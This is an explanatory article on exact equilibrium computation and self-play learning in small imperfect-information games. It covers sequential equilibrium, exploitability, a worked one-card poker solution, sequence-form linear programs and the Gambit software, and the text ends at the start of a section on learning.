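# Exact equilibria and self-play learning in small games of imperfect information

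## Game trees, information sets and sequential equilibrium

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which several decision-makers, called players, affect one another's results. Poker is a game of imperfect information because players can't see each other's cards and must bet without knowing the exact position, whereas chess players see every move. For small games of imperfect information, a computer can calculate an exact equilibrium, which is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can do better by changing only their own. A computer can also learn to play these games by self-play, in which agents play many times against copies of themselves or each other and shift towards whatever worked better. Where a game is small enough for both methods, the exact solution can be used to check what the agents learned. Economists and mathematicians developed most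 of the vocabulary needed for this comparison between the 1940s and the 1980s.

### Trees, information sets and memory

An extensive-form game is a game written as a tree. Play starts at the root, and at each position either a player or chance picks the next branch. Chance picks with fixed probabilities, as when cards are dealt from a shuffled deck. Every path ends at a leaf, which gives each player a numerical payoff. Each player wants the highest average payoff they can get.

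Game trees represent hidden information with information sets, which are groups of positions that the player to move cannot tell apart. *Computational Extensive-Form Games* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2018) gives a simple example. Player 1 secretly picks one of two alternatives and seals the choice in an envelope. Player 2 then names one of the same two alternatives. Player 1 then either opens the envelope or destroys it, and wins only by opening it to reveal a choice different from player 2's. When player 2 moves, the game is at one of two positions, which form one information set because player 2 cannot know which has been reached. Both positions must offer the same moves, since any difference would reveal the position, and player 2 must choose in the same way at both.

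Almost all of the theory assumes perfect recall, meaning that players never forget anything they knew or did. Formally, if two positions lie in the same information set of a player, that player has passed through the same earlier information sets, and made the same moves at them, on the way to either position.

### Three ways to write a strategy

A pure strategy fixes one move at each of a player's information sets, including those that the player's own earlier moves rule out. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies, and the player draws one before the game and follows it throughout. A behaviour strategy is a separate probability distribution over moves at each information set. A player with 20 information sets and two moves at each has 2²⁰ pure strategies, a little over a million. A mixed strategy needs a probability for each of them, while a behaviour strategy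 needs only 20 numbers.

Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that, for a player with perfect recall, every mixed strategy has a corresponding behaviour strategy that reaches each leaf with the same probability, whatever the opponents do. Bonanno's *Game Theory* (2015) gives an example in which a player first chooses *a* or *b*, and after *b* may later have to choose *e* or *f*. The mixed strategy puts probability 1/12 on the plan (*a*, *e*), 4/12 on (*a*, *f*), 2/12 on (*b*, *e*) and 5/12 on (*b*, *f*). The behaviour strategy therefore plays *a* with probability 1/12 + 4/12 = 5/12 and *b* with probability 2/12 + 5/12 = 7/12. At the later choice, it plays *e* with probability (2/12)/(7/12) = 2/7 and *f* with probability 5/7.

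Without perfect recall the theorem fails. Suppose that a single player chooses a or b, forgets the choice, and then chooses c or d. A mixed strategy can produce (a, c) half the time and (b, d) the other half, but no behaviour strategy can. To avoid producing (a, d), a behaviour strategy must either never play a, which rules out (a, c), or always play c, which rules out (b, d).

Once every player has a behaviour strategy, the probability of reaching a position is the product of the probabilities of the moves leading to it. Write β for the whole collection of strategies, and P(z | β) for the probability that play ends at leaf z. Player i's expected payoff is then

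Uᵢ(β) = Σ P(z | β) · uᵢ(z), summed over all leaves z,

where uᵢ(z) is the payoff to i at z. A best response is a strategy that makes this number as large as possible while the other players' strategies stay fixed. In a Nash equilibrium every player's strategy is a best response to the others. Every finite game with perfect recall has at least one Nash equilibrium in behaviour strategies.

### An empty threat

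A game with only two moves can expose a weakness of Nash equilibrium. Graf, Engesser and Nebel (2024) use a game of the following form in *Symbolic Computation of Sequential Equilibria*. Player 1 chooses Out or In. Out ends the game and gives player 1 a payoff of 1 and player 2 a payoff of 2. After In, player 2 sees the move and chooses Punish, which gives both players 0, or Accept, which gives player 1 a payoff of 2 and player 2 a payoff of 1.

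Suppose that player 1 plays Out and player 2 plans to punish. This is a Nash equilibrium, because player 1 would get 0 instead of 1 by switching to In, and player 2 gets 2 under any plan, since play never reaches player 2's decision. Yet if player 1 did play In, player 2 would have to give up a payoff of 1 to punish. Any plan that punishes with probability at least one half also keeps player 1 out, so the game has a range of equilibria that rest on a threat player 2 would have no reason to carry out.

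Expected payoff puts no weight on positions that play reaches with probability zero, which game theorists call off-path. Reinhard Selten's remedy, subgame perfection, requires a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including the whole game. A subgame is a part of the tree that starts at a single position and contains everything after it, without splitting any information set. In the example, player 2's decision after In forms a subgame, and its only equilibrium is Accept. Player 1 foresees this and plays In. When every player sees every move, you can always find such an equilibrium by working backwards from the leaves.

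### Why subgames are not enough

Now two moves, Left and Right, replace In. Player 2 learns only that player 1 came in, and so has a single information set with two positions.

| Play | Payoff to player 1 | Payoff to player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Out | 1 | 2 |
| Left, then Punish | 0 | 0 |
| Left, then Accept | 2 | 1 |
| Right, then Punish | 0 | 0 |
| Right, then Accept | 0 | 2 |

Accept is better for player 2 after both Left and Right. Out together with the empty threat to punish is still a Nash equilibrium, and here subgame perfection does not rule it out. A smaller subgame would have to start at one of player 2's two positions, which would split the information set. The only subgame is therefore the whole game, where these strategies are already a Nash equilibrium. Hidden information leaves very few subgames in which to apply subgame perfection.

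Whether player 2 is choosing well at the information set can depend on how likely player 2 thinks each position is. On the equilibrium path, Bayes' rule gives each probability as the chance of reaching the position divided by the chance of reaching the information set. Off the path, both chances are zero, so the rule is undefined. As the economist Igal Milchtaich explains, the standard remedy is to make the beliefs part of the solution.

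### Assessments and sequential equilibrium

David Kreps and Robert Wilson built their equilibrium concept on this idea. A solution, for Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Sequential Equilibria*, has to specify what players believe about the course of the game at every information set, including those off the equilibrium path. The strategies β and the beliefs μ together make up an assessment, where μ(h) is the probability that the player to move attaches to position h within its information set. Graf and colleagues write the payoff that player i then expects from an information set I, the believed utility, as

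Uᵢ(β, μ | I) = Σ uᵢ(z) · Σ μ(h) · P(z | h, β).

The outer sum runs over the leaves z and the inner sum over the positions h in I, and P(z | h, β) is the probability that play starting from h ends at z. The double sum adds up the average payoffs from the positions the player might be in, each weighted by the player's belief in that position.

An assessment is sequentially rational if no player, at any information set, can raise this number by changing strategy:

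Uᵢ(β′, μ | I) ≤ Uᵢ(β, μ | I) for every β′ that differs from β only in player i's strategy.

In the game with Left and Right, let q be the probability that player 2 assigns to Left. Under this belief, player 2's expected utility is 0 from punishing and q · 1 + (1 − q) · 2 = 2 − q from accepting, which is at least 1. Accepting is therefore better for every q, so the threat to punish is not credible and player 1 enters with Left.

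Beliefs need a condition of their own, because a player free to believe anything could justify too much. Kreps and Wilson's condition is consistency. Take a sequence of strategy collections β¹, β², and so on, in which every available move has positive probability. Play can then reach every information set, and Bayes' rule gives exactly one system of beliefs for each:

μⁿ(h) = P(h | βⁿ) / P(I | βⁿ) for each position h in I.

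The assessment (β, μ) is consistent if some such sequence has βⁿ approaching β and μⁿ approaching μ. A sequential equilibrium is an assessment that is both sequentially rational and consistent. Voorneveld (2015) explains in *Game theory SF2972, Extensive form games* that consistency makes the beliefs fit the strategies, while sequential rationality makes the strategies optimal given the beliefs.

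Bonanno gives an example in which consistency rules out a belief that Bayes' rule at reached information sets allows. Player 1 chooses a, b or c, and player 3 has no move after c. After b, player 2 chooses d or e. Player 3 then moves without knowing whether play came through a, through b and d, or through b and e. The strategies prescribe c for player 1 and d for player 2, so player 3's information set is off-path, and Bayes' rule allows player 3 to believe that play came through b and e. To test this belief for consistency, suppose player 1 slips to a with probability p and to b with probability r, player 2 slips to e with probability s, and all three probabilities shrink to zero. The belief in the path through b and e is then r · s / (p + r), which is at most s and therefore also shrinks to zero. Consistency excludes this belief, but player 3 can still divide the probability between the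 other two positions in any proportion, since p and r can shrink at any relative speed.

Consistency therefore also allows rather odd beliefs. Suppose player 2 gets 3 instead of 0 for punishing after Right in the table above. Punish then has a believed utility of 3 − 3q against 2 − q for Accept, so it is the better choice whenever q is below one half. If player 1 slips to Right three times as often as to Left, q is 1/4 in the limit, so player 2 punishes and player 1 stays out. This is a sequential equilibrium, even though player 2 would believe, if called on to move, that player 1 had probably played Right, which gives player 1 a payoff of 0 under either reply, while Out gives 1. The definition allows this because, as Graf and colleagues point out, whether an assessment is consistent depends on the shape of the tree and not on the payoffs. The altered game has another sequential equilibrium,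 in which player 1 plays Left and player 2 accepts, and the definition provides no basis for selecting one over the other.

Consistency is also hard to check. Showing that an assessment is consistent requires producing a suitable sequence, and *A Characterization of Sequential Equilibrium through ε-Perfect γ-Sequential Equilibrium* (2025) notes that the definition doesn't explain how to construct one. Showing that an assessment is inconsistent is harder, Bonanno notes, because one must prove that every possible sequence fails. Graf and colleagues avoid this by turning the condition into a finite set of polynomial equations. Kreps and Wilson, who introduced consistency, claimed that consistent off-path beliefs always follow by Bayes' rule from some alternative set of strategies. Kreps and Ramey corrected this claim five years later in *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality*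 (1987).

### Between Nash and the trembling hand

Kreps and Wilson proved that every finite extensive-form game with perfect recall has a sequential equilibrium. Greinecker, Meier and Podczeck (2026), in *Sequential Equilibria in a Class of Infinite Extensive Form Games*, call the concept the leading formulation of the idea that a strategy should be optimal from every contingency onward. They observe that the original definition does not work when a player chooses from a continuum, such as all prices between 0 and 1, because uncountably many moves cannot each have positive probability. Their paper extends the concept to some games of this kind. Every game in the following sections is finite.

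The strategies in a sequential equilibrium always form a subgame-perfect equilibrium, and hence a Nash equilibrium. Selten's trembling-hand perfect equilibrium is stricter than sequential equilibrium and also uses small mistakes. *The complexity of computing a (quasi-)perfect equilibrium* (Etessami, 2014) defines it using ε-perfect strategies. A set of strategies is ε-perfect if every move has positive probability and any move with a probability above ε is a best choice at its information set, given that everybody makes these mistakes. A trembling-hand perfect equilibrium is a limit of such strategies as ε goes to zero. Every trembling-hand perfect equilibrium is a sequential equilibrium when paired with suitable beliefs, but some sequential equilibria are not trembling-hand perfect.

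Sequential and perfect equilibrium differ in how they use mistakes. In a sequential equilibrium, mistakes only generate beliefs, and a strategy has to be optimal in the limit. In a perfect equilibrium, the strategy has to be optimal against the mistakes themselves. Suppose player 1 chooses Up or Down while player 2 simultaneously chooses Left or Right. The payoffs, with player 1's first, are (1, 1) for Up and Left, (2, 0) for Up and Right, (0, 2) for Down and Left, and (2, 2) for Down and Right. Down and Right is a Nash equilibrium, and it is also sequential because neither player has an off-path information set. But if player 2 plays Left by mistake with probability ε, Up earns player 1 an average of 2 − ε and Down only 2 − 2ε. Up is better for any ε > 0, so Down and Right is not perfect.

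Kreps and Wilson also gave an equivalent definition without beliefs, which Halpern and colleagues restate. Strategies belong to a sequential equilibrium exactly when they are the limit of strategies that give every action positive probability and are nearly optimal at every information set, with the shortfall going to zero. Etessami reports that sequential and perfect equilibria coincide in generic games, meaning those whose payoffs avoid certain exceptional ties, though he adds that many natural games are not generic. Perfect Bayesian equilibrium is a family of concepts that constrain off-path beliefs less than sequential equilibrium does.

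### Exploitability

These definitions don't measure how far a strategy is from equilibrium, which is usually the first thing one wants to know about a learner. In two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, the common measure is exploitability. By the minimax theorem, each such game has a value v, meaning that player 1 has a strategy that secures at least v on average against any opponent, and player 2 has one that holds player 1 to at most v on average. A strategy's exploitability is how far it falls short of its player's value when the opponent plays a best response. It is zero exactly when the strategy is part of a Nash equilibrium.

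In matching pennies, player 1 wins 1 if two coins show the same side and loses 1 otherwise. The value of the game is 0, and each player shows heads half the time in equilibrium. A player 1 who shows heads 60 per cent of the time loses an average of 0.2 a round to an opponent who always shows tails, so this strategy has an exploitability of 0.2.

Papers define exploitability differently for a pair of strategies. *Easy as ABCs* (2024) adds the two players' figures together. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) calls that sum NashConv and uses *exploitability* for the sum divided by the number of players, as does *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (2026). Results from different papers can therefore differ by a factor of two. If the biased player meets one who plays heads and tails equally, for example, the pair scores 0.2 by the first convention and 0.1 by the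 second. Either figure can be computed without knowing v, because the two players' values cancel, but it requires exact best responses, which means going through the entire tree. That is easy for a toy game but infeasible for two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, which has about 10¹⁶⁰ decision points.

Exploitability is measured in payoff and is a poor guide to the distance between two strategies. If a player chooses between a move that always yields 0 and one that always loses 0.001 points, equilibrium requires the first move with certainty. A player who always makes the second is as far from equilibrium as the probabilities allow but has an exploitability of only 0.001. If the second move instead loses 1,000 points, a player who makes it once in a thousand times has almost the equilibrium probabilities but an exploitability of 1. When a game has several equilibria, the distance is not well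 defined until one of them is specified. Some errors also have no effect on exploitability. A bad plan for an off-path information set does not raise exploitability if the opponent would have to give up more to reach that set than they would gain from the error.

*Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) extends exploitability to games with more than two players by considering how much each player could gain by deviating alone. A value of zero still means that the strategies form a Nash equilibrium, but an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees its player protection against opponents who play something else. Small values are also harder to interpret. Etessami notes that with three or more players, strategies from which nobody can gain more than a small amount by deviating may be far from any actual equilibrium,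 unless that amount is extraordinarily small.

### What a solver has and a learner lacks

An exact solver starts from the whole game tree, including every position, information set and payoff, while a self-play learner usually has only the results of the games it has played. This difference can affect the outcome even in the two-move game with Out and In. Suppose two learners play it repeatedly and player 2 is at first inclined to punish. Player 1 tries In a few times, gets 0, and turns to Out, which gives 1. Each trial of In also gives player 2 a chance to learn that Accept yields more than Punish. If player 2 adjusts quickly, player 1 soon meets an acceptance and the pair moves to In and Accept. If player 1 gives up sooner, the trials stop, and player 2 keeps getting 2 per game with no further results to correct its plan to punish. The learners have then settled on a Nash equilibrium that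 is not subgame perfect. The outcome depends on their learning speeds and on how long player 1 keeps experimenting. The solver needs no trials because it compares player 2's payoffs of 0 and 1 directly, at a position that play may never reach.

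## One-card poker: computing the exact equilibrium

Stripped-down poker is a card game for two players with only three information sets. Reiley, Urbancic and Walker (2008), in *Stripped-Down Poker*, presented it as a classroom game for teaching bluffing, mixed strategies and Bayes' rule. The Gambit Project's *Stripped-down poker*, a tutorial for the free game-solving software Gambit, uses a version in which Alice and Bob each put $1 in the pot. Alice then gets a card from a deck with equal numbers of Kings and Queens, and Bob does not see it. She either folds, which gives Bob the pot, or bets another $1. After a bet, Bob either folds, which gives Alice the pot, or calls by adding $1 himself. Alice then shows her card and wins the pot with a King or loses it with a Queen. Her net payoffs are:

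| Alice's card | Alice folds | Alice bets, Bob folds | Alice bets, Bob calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| King | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Queen | −1 | 1 | −2 |

Bob's payoff is always the negative of Alice's, so the game is zero-sum. Alice knows her card, so she has two information sets with one position each. Bob has a single information set with two positions, because he can't tell whether Alice bet with a King or a Queen.

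### Solving by indifference

With a King, Alice earns at least 1 by betting and loses 1 by folding, so she always bets. The two remaining unknowns are the probability b that Alice bluffs by betting with a Queen and the probability c that Bob calls.

Alice has a King and bets half the time, and has a Queen and bets b/2 of the time. After a bet, Bob should therefore believe that she has a Queen with probability

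(b/2) / (1/2 + b/2) = b / (1 + b).

Calling wins Bob 2 against a Queen and loses him 2 against a King, for an average of (2b − 2)/(1 + b). Folding loses him 1. The two are equal when b = 1/3. Bob does better by always calling if Alice bluffs more often than that, and by always folding if she bluffs less often.

Alice gets −1 if she folds a Queen. If she bets, she gets −2 with probability c and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1 − 3c. This average equals −1 when c = 2/3.

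No other pair of probabilities is an equilibrium. If b were above 1/3, Bob would always call, and Alice would do better by never bluffing. If b were below 1/3, Bob would always fold, and Alice would do better by always bluffing. So b must be 1/3, and Alice is willing to mix only if c is 2/3.

In equilibrium Alice averages 2/3 · 2 + 1/3 · 1 = 5/3 with a King and −1 with a Queen, so the game is worth (5/3 − 1)/2 = 1/3 to her. She has this advantage because Bob can't see her card. If he could, he would fold against a King and call against a Queen, so Alice would stop bluffing and average 0. She would also average 0 if she never bluffed in the original game, since Bob would then fold to every bet.

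Neither player gains by mixing in exactly these proportions. When Bob calls two-thirds of the time, Alice loses an average of 1 with a Queen whether or not she bluffs. Her bluffing probability matters only because any other would give Bob a reason to change his strategy. This is a problem for a learner that adjusts to differences in its own payoff, since Alice's two options have the same expected payoff.

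The same arithmetic gives the exploitability of any other strategy. If Alice bluffs with probability b, she averages b when Bob always folds and (1 − b)/2 when he always calls, so a best-responding Bob holds her to the smaller of the two. She averages 0 against him if she never bluffs or always bluffs, so both strategies have an exploitability of 1/3. If Bob calls with probability c, a best-responding Alice averages the larger of c/2 and 1 − c. Bob therefore loses much less by calling too often than by calling too rarely. If he always calls, he loses an average of 1/2 a game, which is 1/6 more than at equilibrium, and if he never calls, he loses 1, which is 2/3 more.

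This Nash equilibrium is also sequential, because play reaches every information set. Alice holds each card half the time, and Bob faces a bet with probability 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3. Bayes' rule therefore determines all beliefs, and after a bet Bob assigns probability 1/4 to the Queen and 3/4 to the King. These beliefs are consistent because, if the players make small mistakes that shrink to zero, the probability of a bet approaches 2/3 and Bob's beliefs approach 1/4 and 3/4. The strategies are also optimal at each information set. If they weren't, a player could earn more overall by changing the choice at a set that play reaches, which a Nash equilibrium rules out.

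### Strategies and sequences

Indifference is easy to use when you can guess which moves the players mix. At an information set with two moves, the player may always choose one, always choose the other, or mix them. Even this game has 3³ = 27 combinations, although the argument about the King eliminates two-thirds of them. A computer needs a procedure that doesn't depend on good guesses.

The traditional procedure is to list every pure strategy and write the game as a table. Alice has four pure strategies and Bob has two. Averaged over the two cards, Alice's payoffs are:

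| Alice's strategy | Bob calls | Bob folds |
|---|---|---|
| Bet with either card | 0 | 1 |
| Bet with a King, fold a Queen | 1/2 | 0 |
| Fold a King, bet with a Queen | −3/2 | 0 |
| Fold either card | −1 | −1 |

In equilibrium Alice plays the top row with probability 1/3 and the row below it with probability 2/3, so she bluffs a third of the time. Each additional information set with two moves doubles the number of rows, so with a thirteen-rank deck Alice would have 2¹³ = 8,192 pure strategies. Some games allow a shorter table, because a strategy need not specify moves at information sets that the player's own earlier moves rule out, but none of Alice's choices here rules out another.

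The sequence form avoids the table of strategies. A sequence is the list of a player's own moves on the way to a position. Alice has five sequences: the empty one (∅), and KB, KF, QB and QF, for betting or folding with a King or a Queen. Bob has three: ∅, C for calling and F for folding. Each additional information set with two moves adds two sequences, so with thirteen ranks Alice would have 27 sequences instead of 8,192 strategies.

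Sequences are sufficient because the probability of reaching a leaf is a product of three factors, one each from Alice, Bob and chance, and Alice's factor depends only on her own moves along the way. A strategy therefore only needs to give each sequence a weight, which is the probability that the player makes all of its moves when given the opportunity. Researchers call such a set of weights a realization plan. The weights must be non-negative, and at each information set the weights of the continuations must add up to the weight of the sequence that led there:

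x(∅) = 1, x(KB) + x(KF) = x(∅), x(QB) + x(QF) = x(∅) for Alice;

y(∅) = 1, y(C) + y(F) = y(∅) for Bob.

In the behaviour strategy, the probability of an action is the weight of the sequence ending in that action divided by the weight of the sequence it extends. The payoff matrix has a row for each of Alice's sequences and a column for each of Bob's. Each entry is Alice's payoff at the corresponding leaf times 1/2, the probability of the card, or 0 if the pair leads to no leaf.

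| | ∅ | C | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| KB | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| KF | −1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| QB | 0 | −1 | 1/2 |
| QF | −1/2 | 0 | 0 |

This matrix is larger than the table of strategies because the game is so small. Savani and von Stengel (2014) give an example in *Game Theory Explorer* where the sequence form is more compact. One player has four information sets and sixteen pure strategies, of which twelve remain after removing irrelevant choices. A mixed strategy over these twelve requires eleven independent probabilities, while the sequence form requires four.

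### The linear program and its dual

Alice's expected payoff is now the sum of all matrix entries, each multiplied by the weights of its row and column. Once one player's weights are fixed, this sum is linear in the other's, so linear programming can solve the game. A linear program maximises or minimises a linear expression subject to linear equations and inequalities.

Suppose Alice has chosen her weights. After a bet, Bob can hold her to x(KB) − x(QB) by calling or to ½x(KB) + ½x(QB) by folding, and he picks whichever is smaller. If v stands for that smaller amount, Alice should

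maximise v − ½x(KF) − ½x(QF)

subject to v ≤ x(KB) − x(QB), v ≤ ½x(KB) + ½x(QB), x(KB) + x(KF) = 1, x(QB) + x(QF) = 1, and all x ≥ 0.

At x(KB) = 1 and x(QB) = 1/3, both upper limits on v are 2/3. The objective is then 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3.

Bob has a linear program of his own. Let u(K) and u(Q) be upper limits on what Alice can collect from deals of a King and of a Queen, each already multiplied by the 1/2 chance of that card. Bob should

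minimise u(K) + u(Q)

subject to u(K) ≥ y(C) + ½y(F), u(K) ≥ −½, u(Q) ≥ −y(C) + ½y(F), u(Q) ≥ −½, y(C) + y(F) = 1, and all y ≥ 0.

With y(C) = 2/3, the lowest possible values are u(K) = 5/6 and u(Q) = −1/2, and their sum is again 1/3.

The two programs are duals of each other. Any weights that satisfy Alice's constraints give a payoff she can guarantee, and any that satisfy Bob's give a payoff he can hold her to, so the first cannot exceed the second. If the two are equal, both solutions are optimal. You can check this with a few lines of arithmetic in fractions, without trusting the solver.

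von Stengel (1999), in *Computing Equilibria for Two-Person Games*, derives such a pair for any two-player zero-sum game. He starts with player 1's best response to a fixed strategy y, which is itself a linear program. Its dual has the same optimal value, and y appears only linearly in the dual's constraints. Player 2 can therefore treat y as a variable and minimise over it, which gives the second player's program. John von Neumann and George Dantzig noticed the connection between games and linear programming in the late 1940s.

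### When the game is not zero-sum

In a general-sum game Bob has a payoff matrix of his own, B, alongside Alice's matrix A, and he no longer gains by holding her payoff down. Both players still have to choose best responses, and duality provides a test for that. Write the constraints on the weights as Ex = e and Fy = f. The weights x and y then form a Nash equilibrium exactly when there are numbers u and v such that

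r = Eᵀu − Ay ≥ 0 and s = Fᵀv − Bᵀx ≥ 0,

and such that, for each sequence, the weight multiplied by the matching entry of r or s is zero.

The entries of r and s are slacks, which measure how far a sequence falls short of the best available choice. Under the condition on the products, a player can use a sequence only if its slack is zero. In the poker game, Alice's sequence KF has weight 0 and slack 5/6 + 1/2 = 4/3, while QB and QF both have positive weight and zero slack. Mathematicians call this a linear complementarity problem because everything in it is linear except the requirement that at least one of each pair of numbers be zero.

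The sum of all these products is eᵀu + fᵀv − xᵀ(A + B)y. Zero-sum games are easier because B = −A, so the last term disappears and reducing the sum to zero is a linear program. In other games, that term multiplies Alice's weights by Bob's, so the sum is not linear.

Pivoting algorithms solve the problem by moving from one partial solution to the next. Carlton Lemke and Joseph Howson published one for games in table form in 1964. In von Stengel's example, player 1 chooses among three rows and player 2 between two columns. Player 1's payoffs by row are (0, 6), (2, 5) and (3, 3), and player 2's are (1, 0), (0, 2) and (4, 3). The algorithm begins by letting player 1 use the middle row, whether or not this is a best response.

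1. Player 2's best response to the middle row is the right column.
2. Player 1's best response to the right column is the top row. Player 1 shifts probability from the middle row to the top row until the left column is as good for player 2 as the right, which happens when the top row has probability 2/3.
3. Player 2 shifts probability to the left column until the middle row is again a best response for player 1, which happens at probability 1/3.

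Every row and column in use is now a best response, so the players are at an equilibrium. This game has two others. Starting from another row or column may lead to a different equilibrium, but in some games, trying every starting row and column still doesn't find them all.

Game Theory Explorer, the web-based program that Savani and von Stengel describe, uses a related algorithm for the sequence form, which Lemke published in 1965. The user chooses any starting strategy for each player, called the prior. Each player responds to a blend of the opponent's prior and current strategy, and the weight w on the prior falls from 1 to 0.

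If the prior in the poker game gives every move probability 1/2, then at w = 1 Alice bets with both cards and Bob always calls. As w falls, the blended probability that Bob calls, 1 − w/2, rises until it reaches 2/3 at w = 2/3, where Alice stops bluffing. Bob then faces a blend with fewer and fewer bluffs. At w = 1/2 he becomes indifferent and reduces his own probability of calling to 5/6, which makes Alice indifferent too. From there both players mix. As w goes from 1/2 to 0, Alice's probability of bluffing rises from 0 to 1/3 and Bob's probability of calling falls from 5/6 to 2/3. The computer only has to calculate the points at which the set of moves in use changes, and it can do so in exact fractions.

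In a game with several equilibria, different priors can lead to different ones. When many random priors all lead to the same equilibrium, Savani and von Stengel suggest it as a plausible way to play, but they do not take this as proof that it is the only one.

### From Romanovskii to Gambit

Von Stengel credits the idea of replacing strategies with sequences to I. V. Romanovskii (1962), Reinhard Selten (1988), Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo (1992), and himself (1996), all independently. In 1972 Robert Wilson avoided the long table in another way, by generating pure strategies from the tree only as the algorithm needed them. Koller and Megiddo (1992) proved that a computer can solve two-player zero-sum games with perfect recall in time polynomial in the size of the tree, whereas without perfect recall the problem is NP-hard. The sequence-form algorithms now in common use go back to *Fast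 algorithms for finding randomized strategies in game trees* (Koller, Megiddo and von Stengel, 1994).

Gambit began in the mid-1980s as a set of BASIC programs that Richard McKelvey wrote at the California Institute of Technology, according to the Gambit Project's *About Gambit*. Theodore Turocy has led the project since 2002, and Rahul Savani has co-led it since 2023. Von Stengel contributed to its sequence-form solvers. *Gambit Documentation* (2026) lists ten methods for computing equilibria. A test release of version 17 added an eleventh, hp, in September 2026.

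| Method in Gambit | Games | Result |
|---|---|---|
| lp: linear program | two players, constant-sum | one equilibrium, exact |
| lcp: linear complementarity | two players | one or more equilibria, exact |
| enummixed: enumeration | two players | all extreme equilibria, exact |
| enumpure: enumeration | any number of players | equilibria without mixing |
| enumpoly: polynomial equations | any number of players | approximate, searches for all |
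| gnm, ipa, simpdiv, logit, hp: path-following and related methods | any number of players | approximate |
| liap: minimisation from random starts | any number of players | approximate, may find none |

Constant-sum games include zero-sum games. "Extreme" equilibria are the corner points from which the full set can be built. Exact results are possible because every two-player game with rational payoffs and chance probabilities has equilibria in rational numbers. For the poker game, lcp returns the fractions 1/3 and 2/3. The gnm solver works on the table of strategies in floating-point arithmetic and gives the strategy of always betting a probability of 0.33333333333866677.

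Users of the approximate methods set a tolerance, the most a player may gain by deviating, as a share of the difference between the game's highest and lowest payoffs. In the tutorial, logit with a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ takes about 8 milliseconds and gives a bluffing probability of 0.33384 and a calling probability of 0.66704. That bluffing probability has an exploitability of about 0.00025. A tolerance of 10⁻⁸ takes almost twice as long and gives probabilities correct to about seven decimal places.

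By default, Gambit solves a game on its tree rather than on the table of strategies. The Gambit Project's *Computing Nash equilibria* recommends this because the tree is often much more compact. The difference is greatest when finding every equilibrium. Savani and von Stengel report that the best algorithms for listing all equilibria from the table take prohibitively long once each player has more than 25 or 30 pure strategies. Alice has 8,192 pure strategies in the thirteen-rank version, but her linear program for that version would need only 27 weights.

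Exact arithmetic does not protect against software errors. The change log in the Gambit Project's *Install* records that, before January 2026, the sequence-form solvers gave incorrect results for games with payoffs at positions in the middle of the tree. An earlier fault made lp return strategies that weren't equilibria in games with chance moves after the start. Calculating how much each player could gain by deviating from a solution is therefore a worthwhile check, and it is much easier than finding the solution. Gambit stopped reporting beliefs at off-path information sets in March 2026, so anyone who wants a sequential equilibrium has to find those beliefs by other means. The July 2026 release can load games directly from OpenSpiel, a software library that researchers use to train learning agents, so they can give the same game to an exact solver and a learner without rewriting it.

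### More than two players

With three or more players, the expected payoff of a move depends on products of the other players' probabilities, so the equilibrium conditions become polynomial equations. The solutions can be irrational, and linear programs and Lemke's algorithm no longer apply. Most methods instead start from a simple artificial game with a known solution and gradually change it into the real one, following the solution as it changes.

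Hou (2026), in *Two Sequence-Form Interior-Point Differentiable Path-Following Method to Compute Nash Equilibria*, uses realization plans to follow a path to a Nash equilibrium as a variable t falls from 1 toward 0. At t = 1 the payoffs have no influence, and the only solution is a starting point chosen by the user, with positive weight on every sequence. As t falls, the real payoffs count for more, while a logarithmic term keeps every weight above zero. Hou proves that the path exists and leads to a Nash equilibrium as t approaches zero. The program stops when t drops below 10⁻⁴, so the answer is close to an equilibrium but not exact.

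Hou tested two versions of the method, each with a different form of the logarithmic term, on 20 random games of each size. In the three-player games below, players take turns choosing between two moves. A game's size is the number of dimensions in which the program follows the path. The poker game would have a size of 10 by this measure.

| Moves per game | Leaves | Size | Median time, both versions | Runs that failed |
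|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 49 | 5.2 | none |
| 6 | 64 | 97 | 21.4 and 23.4 | none |
| 7 | 128 | 193 | 157.2 and 121.8 | none |
| 8 | 256 | 385 | 1,048.0 and 988.9 | 25% and 15% |

Hou does not state the unit of time, so only the ratios are informative. Each additional move doubles the size of the game and makes the computation four to eight times as long. At eight moves, when the game still has only 256 leaves, some runs exceeded the limits on time or steps. The shape of the tree also matters, since the method solved every game in a set of four-player games with sizes up to 241 and play lasting up to 40 moves.

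Other recent methods look for equilibria that satisfy a refinement. *A Sequence-Form Path-Following Method for Selecting Normal-Form Perfect Equilibria* (Hou, Cao and colleagues, 2026) starts from logistic quantal response equilibrium, in which players choose better strategies more often but not always. The probability of a pure strategy is proportional to exp(λ · payoff), so play is uniformly random at λ = 0 and approaches a Nash equilibrium as λ grows. That limit may rely on choices that would be bad if an opponent made a mistake. Hou and colleagues therefore calculate each strategy's payoff against opponents who make small mistakes, and let the mistakes vanish as λ grows. The limit is normal-form perfect, a version of trembling-hand perfection in which the mistakes are in the choice of whole strategies. Calculating this directly would require a probability for every pure strategy, but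 they prove that a calculation on sequences gives the same result.

*A Sequence-Form Characterization and Differentiable Path-Following Method* (2025) computes normal-form perfect equilibria for any number of players by following a path with logarithmic terms. *Characterization and Computation of Normal-Form Proper Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* (2026) extends the sequence-form approach to proper equilibrium, a stricter refinement in which players make more harmful mistakes much less often than less harmful ones. A normal-form perfect equilibrium may not be sequential, or even subgame perfect, because normal-form perfection concerns mistakes in choosing whole strategies, not separate mistakes at each information set.

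## One-card poker: learning by self-play

The linear program for stripped-down poker starts from the complete payoff matrix. Self-play learners start from two arbitrary strategies, play them against each other, and change each one in response to the payoffs. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose both learners already know that Alice should always bet a King. They still have to learn the probability b that Alice bluffs with a Queen and the probability c that Bob calls. Alice's average payoff is

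U = (c + 2b − 3bc) / 2.

Alice adjusts b to raise U, and Bob adjusts c to lower it. The exact solution is b = 1/3 and c = 2/3, where U = 1/3.

### Learning the value of each move

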